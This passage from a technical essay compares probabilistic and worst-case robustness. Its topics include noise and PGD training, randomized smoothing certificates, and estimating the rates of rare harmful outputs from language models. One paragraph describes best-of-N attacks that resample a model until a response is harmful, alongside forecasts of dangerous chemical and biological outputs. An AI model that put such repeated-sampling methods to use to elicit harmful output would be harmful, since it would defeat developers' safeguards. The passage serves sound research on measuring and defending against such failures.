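The order reverses at the training radius, where noise training ranks first and PGD training ranks last, three points behind a network with no robustness training. Noise training and KL-PGD are level at a radius of 0.08, and the adversarial methods are well ahead at 0.12.

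The conclusion therefore holds for noise much larger than the training perturbations, but that comparison is also unfair to noise training, because someone who expects noise of 0.12 need not train on noise of 0.03. The benchmark's Gaussian noise is harsher than its uniform noise at the same nominal radius. A ResNet-18 trained on the Gaussian noise had a clean accuracy of 93.32% and classified 85.32% of uniform perturbations correctly at 0.12. The product of these is 79.6%, which matches PGD training in a tenth of the training time. At 0.10 the product is 86.0%, higher than for any adversarial method in the table. PGD training is still better on Gaussian test noise with a radius of 0.12, at 76.7% compared with 65.8%.

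The balance shifts further with other networks and image sets. The next table gives the same calculation for uniform noise, with the average share of correctly classified perturbations over all test images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR-10.

| Network and images | Noise training, 0.03 | PGD training, 0.03 | Noise training, 0.12 | PGD training, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
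| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 83.5 | 66.4 | 79.5 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 86.3 | 69.3 | 82.6 |
| ViT-Large, CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 64.0 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 46.4 |

ViT-Large is a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, pretrained on other images. With ordinary fine-tuning and no noise, it scores 86.7% at a radius of 0.12, which is also better than PGD training. PGD training took 950 seconds per pass, compared with 82 for training with noise. On TinyImageNet, PGD training lowers clean accuracy to 50.11%, a drop too large for its greater stability under noise to offset.

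One of the benchmark's claims fails even without changing the denominator. Zhang and colleagues write that PGD training beat noise training "in all settings", based on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. On MNIST, where the training radius was 0.3, a PGD-trained network classified 90.42% of Gaussian perturbations correctly at a radius of 0.45, compared with 99.52% for a network trained on Laplace noise.

### Why the gap between training and test differs

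Zhang and colleagues also find that noise and CVaR training generalise better than PGD training. On the ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD was 25.02 points lower on test images than on training images for the PGD-trained network, 1.13 points lower for CVaR and 0.04 for noise. The noise-trained network's gap is uninformative because the network has almost no accuracy under attack on either set. The gaps under random noise are more informative: 11.4 points for PGD training at a radius of 0.03, 4.83 for noise training and 3.9 for CVaR.

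Their explanation uses algorithmic stability, which is a measure of how much a trained network would change if someone replaced one of its training examples. If the change is always small, the network can't depend much on any single example, and its average loss on new data must be close to its training loss. Stability depends on how abruptly the gradient of the loss changes during training. Building on work by Xiao and colleagues, they assume that for any two settings of the parameters,

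$$\|\nabla f(\theta_2) - \nabla f(\theta_1)\| \;\le\; \psi\,\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| + \eta$$

An ordinary smooth loss has $\eta = 0$, so a tiny step in the parameters changes the gradient only a little. Under adversarial training, a tiny step can make a different perturbation the worst one, and the gradient then jumps. The constant $\eta$ limits the size of the jump, and in their theorem it grows with the perturbation radius. If $G$ bounds the size of the gradient, then after $T$ updates on $N$ examples with a suitably decreasing learning rate, the gap is at most

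$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{2G^2 + N G\,\eta}{\psi\,(N-1)}\,T$$

The part with $G^2$ shrinks as $N$ grows. In the part with $\eta$, the two factors of $N$ nearly cancel, which leaves about $G\eta T/\psi$ regardless of the amount of data. This fits the tendency of adversarially trained networks to overfit as training goes on.

Zhang and colleagues then state that the CVaR objective is smooth whenever the underlying loss is, so that $\eta = 0$ and the troublesome term disappears. As stated, this is wrong. Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$, a perturbation $\delta$ uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss $2 + \theta\delta$. For any fixed perturbation the loss is a straight line in $\theta$, which is as smooth as a loss can be. The average over the worst $\rho$ share is

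$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho = 2 + (1-\rho)\,|\theta|$$

and its slope jumps by $2(1-\rho)$ at $\theta = 0$. At $\rho = 0.01$ the jump is 1.98, compared with 2 for the maximum loss. It could hardly be otherwise, because CVaR approaches the maximum as $\rho$ goes to zero. At $\rho = 1$, which is noise training, there is no jump. The stability argument therefore works for noise training, but for CVaR at a strict tolerance it predicts nearly the same trouble as for adversarial training.

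They also use stability to compare the adversarial methods. A penalty on changes in the network's outputs can shrink the jumps. They say this is why PGD training, which has no such penalty, has the largest gap among these methods, and why TRADES has a smaller one (16.12 points under attack). But KL-PGD also has no such penalty, and its gap is even smaller, at 14.57 points.

The noise gaps also have a denominator problem. Zhang and colleagues define the gap as training robustness minus test robustness, which would give the noise-trained network an impossible training robustness of $99.12 + 4.83 = 103.95\%$. The gaps are possible if they are computed over all images, because $93.3 + 4.8$ is 98.1%. For PGD training, the same sum gives about 95%. The PGD-trained network's clean accuracy on training images would then have to be at least about 95%, some 11 points above its clean accuracy on test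 images, and nearly all of its gap under noise would be ordinary overfitting rather than an effect of the noise.

### Other comparisons from 2026

Adversarial training helps greatly under heavy noise in the PAT experiments of Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, as it does in *PRBench*. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a noise scale of 0.1, robustness multiplied by clean accuracy is 46.7% with ordinary training and 78.1% with PGD training.

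One of their baselines raises doubts about where that benefit comes from. A ResNet-18 trained against a single-step attack had collapsed in the usual way, with 0.01% accuracy under PGD. The same product for this network is 77.5%, less than a point behind PGD training, though the gap grows to 11 points at a scale of 0.2. So a network can have much of the noise robustness of adversarial training with almost no protection against attacks.

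*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) covers some of the objectives that the benchmark leaves out. It uses a single training procedure for Wasserstein DRO, a tilted objective based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, and several kinds of data augmentation and label smoothing, alone and in combination. It tests a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 on 19 kinds of image corruption rather than on attacks. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* also uses natural corruptions, on small medical images, and argues that probabilistic robustness is a more practical guide there than the worst case. However, a score that leaves out every scan the network already gets wrong would be a poor basis for choosing between two diagnostic networks.

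## What a probabilistic guarantee is worth against an adversary

A classifier that is right on 99% of an image's perturbations still fails on 1% of them, and an attacker needs to find only one failure. The protection it gives depends on how close the nearest failure is to the image and how easily an attacker can find it.

### The distance that a tolerance ensures

For a linear classifier, the nearest failure is at least as far away as the cap distance from Proposition 4.1 of Robey and colleagues. A random perturbation from a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions moves the input towards the boundary by an approximately normal amount, with a standard deviation of about $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$. A failure share of at most 1% therefore ensures a distance of

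$$s \;\approx\; \frac{2.33\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, the distance an adversary needs to cause a misclassification is 4.2% of $\epsilon$, so an adversary who can use the whole radius has about 24 times that distance. Because this distance is so small in high dimensions, a guarantee with this tolerance requires little loss of accuracy but also gives little protection.

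A stricter tolerance hardly helps:

| Tolerance level | Distance ensured, as a share of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 4.2% |
| one in a million | 8.6% |
| one in a billion | 10.8% |
| about $10^{-194}$ | 50% |

The normal approximation fails that far out, so the last row uses the volume of the cap. For $u = s/\epsilon$, the cap's share of the ball is close to

$$\frac{(1-u^2)^{(d+1)/2}}{u\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

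At $u = 1/2$ the numerator is $0.75^{1536.5}$, or about $10^{-192}$, and the denominator is about 69. The resulting tolerance is too small to check by sampling.

With the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, the guarantee depends on how the classifier spreads its weights. If all 3,072 weights have the same size, a 1% tolerance ensures robustness to changes of up to about 2.4% of the limit, or 0.19/255. Pixel values in digital images can't change by less than 1/255, so this ensures nothing in practice. If the classifier instead puts all its weight on one pixel value, the same tolerance ensures robustness to changes of up to 98% of the limit.

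Neural networks aren't linear, and for an arbitrary classifier the failure share alone doesn't determine the distance to the nearest failure. The failures could include a thin spike that reaches almost to the input, or they could all lie in the ball's outermost shell. In 3,072 dimensions, 1% of the ball's volume lies in the last 0.0003% of its radius, so a classifier that fails on 1% of the ball could have its nearest failure almost $\epsilon$ away.

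Trained networks seem to be much closer to the linear case than to the shell. The CVaR-trained network of Robey and colleagues met the 1% tolerance on most CIFAR-10 test images but had almost no accuracy under PGD. This result rules out the idea that a low share of failures usually comes with distant failures, but it doesn't prove that the network's boundaries are flat, since spikes would produce the same result.

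Another result holds for every classifier, but it concerns noisy copies of an image rather than the original. Suppose a classifier fails on 1% of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all the noisy copies are then within $2.33\sigma$ of a failure, although the original may be far from any error.

### Repeated attempts

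An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier can still try random perturbations until one works. If the failure share is $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a random perturbation causes an error with probability $p = 1\%$, an attacker who samples perturbations independently has a 63% chance of finding an error within 100 tries and a 99% chance within 459. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance reaches 50% after about 693,000 tries.

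A guarantee that tolerates a small share of failing perturbations can protect against blind guessing only if the number of tries is limited. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 1% over 1,000 tries, that share has to be at most about one in 100,000.

Averages over many inputs are harder to convert into an attacker's success rate. The table shows three ways a classifier could have an average failure share of 1% and, for each, the share of inputs on which an attacker succeeds at least once.

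| How failures are spread over inputs | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input has a failure share of 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Failure shares vary (beta distribution, $a = 0.5$, $b = 49.5$) | 1% | 43% | 78% |
| One input in 100 always fails, the others never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one perturbation per input can't distinguish these cases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the beta distribution for the same problem in language models. Their attacker repeatedly samples a model's responses until one is harmful. If the success probabilities of individual prompts follow a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, the expected success rate after $n$ tries is

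$$1 - \frac{B(a,\, b+n)}{B(a,\, b)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The share of prompts that hold out shrinks roughly like $n^{-a}$. Using 100 samples, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 tries with a mean absolute error of 1.66, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. They also found that models which look robust in ordinary tests can become vulnerable quickly as the number of tries grows. An attacker who learns from failed tries would do better than these formulas predict.

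### What samples can certify

Suppose a tester draws $n$ random perturbations of one input and none of them fails. If the failure share were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

With 100 perturbations and no failures, the bound is about 3%, so the usual estimate of ProbAcc(0.01) from 100 perturbations can't certify any image at the 1% tolerance. Certifying one takes 299 perturbations without a failure. In the running example, where the failure share is 1.5%, a sample of 100 would contain no failures 22% of the time.

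Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, which matters when a tester certifies many images. Covering all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at once with 95% confidence raises the number of failure-free perturbations needed per image to about 1,200.

The bound holds only for that input and that distribution. An attacker who changes the image slightly creates a new input with its own failure rate.

### Rare outputs of language models

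Developers of language models have this problem on a larger scale, because they may test a model on thousands of prompts before it answers billions. The randomness here is in the prompts or in the model's sampled answers, and failure rates can be much lower than the tolerances used for images.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random prompts from eight fixed distributions and asked how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely next one. They measured the true probabilities, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, by running each model on about four billion prompts from each distribution. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls, so that plain sampling would nearly always return zero.

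One group of methods used importance sampling, drawing prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely. The other group extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The main method in this second group splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. It then counts how many would produce the target token.

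Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation methods, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find a prompt that causes the failure, so it is at least as hard as the attacker's search. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower such an estimate amounts to adversarial training. They remain interested in activation methods because these might work where the search fails. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. So we can sometimes estimate a failure's probability even when an attacker can't find an input that causes it. The reverse happens with images, where PGD uses gradients to find failures that random sampling would never encounter.

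Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multi-level splitting to the activations of the same kind of small model. Their method had lower bias than recombining activations, which tends to overestimate rare probabilities because uncorrelated parts needn't be independent. But recombination could perform better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. Overestimating is usually the safer error when auditing catastrophic risks. Their own method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so its accuracy also depends on that fit.

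#### Estimating a rate from a failure made common

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt when its answers are sampled at random. In one test, they trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. A sample of 2,000 answers typically contained no failures, which gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the failure rate but doesn't show whether the training made failures rarer.

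Their method reverses the training until failures become common. Let $p_M(u)$ and $p_N(u)$ be the probabilities that the models before and after safety training give to the next token $u$. They sample from

$$p_\alpha(u) \;\propto\; p_M(u)\Big(\frac{p_M(u)}{p_N(u)}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

which is the trained model at $\alpha = -1$, the original at $\alpha = 0$, and an exaggerated reversal of the training above that. At $\alpha = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. The average rate at which the log-probabilities of those failing answers change with $\alpha$ equals the slope of the log failure rate. Following that slope back in a straight line gives an estimate at $\alpha = -1$.

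The slope is exact apart from sampling error, but the straight line is an assumption. In tests on 41 targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the value from direct sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues could estimate rates down to about $10^{-5}$ with about 1,000 labelled answers, while direct sampling can require hundreds of thousands. Their method requires both models' token probabilities, which are available to a developer but often not to an outside tester.

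#### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts. If prompt $i$ causes a bad output with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one in a deployment with $n$ prompts is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

which is the formula for repeated attempts with a different probability at each try. Much of this risk often comes from a few prompts with the largest $p_i$, and an evaluation may not include any of them. Jones and colleagues give each prompt the score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. They then extend the line to rarer prompts.

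For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, when prompts become ten times rarer. If each further tenfold step divides it by 1.5 again, it is about 1.8 for the top 0.001%, so a deployment with 100,000 prompts should contain one with a probability of about 1.7%.

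When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The forecasts are based on the assumptions that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that adversaries don't adapt to the model.

The forecast can fail badly even without an adaptive adversary. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors can occur when a kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, an evaluation with a million prompts probably has none, and a deployment with ten billion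 has about 100.

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model itself so that its highest risk scores follow the line. In their two main test settings, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 without making the worst cases riskier. But the improved forecast is for prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, not for prompts chosen by an attacker.

### Randomized smoothing

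One method does turn a probability under noise into a guarantee against every small perturbation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs an ordinary network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the network gives the answer A on a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies, the majority vote is certain to stay A for every perturbation of Euclidean length below

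$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose an adversary shifts the input by $\delta$. The noisy copies shift too, but their distribution overlaps heavily with the old one, so the network's answers can't change arbitrarily. The most harmful network consistent with $p$ would put all its wrong answers as far as possible in the direction of $\delta$, where the shift raises the probability most. That is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to $\delta$. For such a network, the share of copies with answer A after the shift is

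$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

and this stays above one half exactly when $\|\delta\| < R$. Any other network does at least as well. If $p$ is all that is known about the network, no larger radius is possible.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at this level has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d} \approx 13.9$, so the radius is again 4.2% of the noise. The two results match because both are calculated from the same flat boundary. For a single network, the 4.2% is correct only if the boundary really is flat, while the vote is guaranteed at least that much for any network. A narrow region of errors right next to the image could fool the network, but it would hardly affect the vote.

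Cohen and colleagues train the underlying network on images with added Gaussian noise, so they use the perturbation-averaged objective. This is the weakest relaxation, but it leads to a worst-case guarantee if the deployed classifier takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. The guarantee does not cover the network used alone.

### The price of the vote

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so certification uses a lower confidence bound estimated from $n$ noisy copies of the input. Even if the network predicts the same class for every copy, the bound at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$. This limits the radius to about $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies and about $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000, so a thousand times as much computation increases the largest possible radius by a factor of about 2.5.

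With 100,000 copies, certifying one image on 2019 hardware took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. At that speed, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take about two months, and the researchers certified 500. Prediction without a certificate takes far less computation. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the method gave no answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer on 1%.

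The 2019 ImageNet results show how quickly the guarantee weakens as the radius grows. The last two columns are percentages, and each row uses the best noise level for its radius.

| Certified radius | $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

A radius of 1.0 allows an adversary to change about 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Certifying that radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ would require about four trillion noisy copies of an image, all classified correctly. At $\sigma = 0.5$, about 27,000 copies would be enough, but the network would have to classify more than 99.97% of copies correctly under much heavier noise.

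*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that add adversarial training to the noise, tune the noise level to increase the radius, or certify regions of other shapes. It also notes several negative results about smoothing.

The certificate applies to the ideal vote, which leaves an attacker one way to interfere in practice. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius can make the vote nearly even, and the classifier may then decline to answer. This could disable a system without causing a wrong label.

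### Whether security requires the worst case

Defenders of probabilistic robustness argue that some risk always remains and in practice has to be managed. Zhang and colleagues, in *PRBench*, call these "residual risks" and argue that many applications only need to keep them below an acceptable threshold. Robey and colleagues add that other fields have gained a lot by ignoring rare events. One of their examples is smoothed analysis, which explains why some algorithms are fast in practice despite a terrible worst case. The inputs that make them slow are so specific that adding a little random noise makes them fast again.

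That comparison is weaker than it looks. Bad inputs for such an algorithm are rare in practice because hardly anybody constructs them, whereas an attacker constructs adversarial examples deliberately. Wu and Hilton similarly note that inputs that were extremely rare in a language model's training can become common when an adversary chooses them. Cohen and colleagues argue for guarantees on the grounds that many defences that seemed to work against known attacks later failed against stronger ones. The share of failures under random noise is even weaker evidence than a test against known attacks, because it involves no attack.

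A worst-case guarantee is also conditional, since it covers only the chosen perturbation set and an attacker can use perturbations outside it. The smoothing certificate also has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but that chance comes from noise that the defender draws and the attacker neither sees in advance nor controls. Probabilistic robustness instead takes the probability over perturbations, which the attacker chooses.

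The dispute is therefore largely about where the perturbation comes from. If it comes from sensor noise, a failure share of 1% means one error in 100 readings, and critics who demand worst-case robustness are asking for protection that nobody needs. If it comes from an attacker who can only guess and is locked out after five tries, the same failure share gives them a 4.9% chance of success on each input, which may be acceptable for a photo album but not for a bank. Against an attacker who can compute gradients, the failure share gives no usable bound on the chance of success, so the defender needs either a certificate or a classifier that has survived strong attacks.
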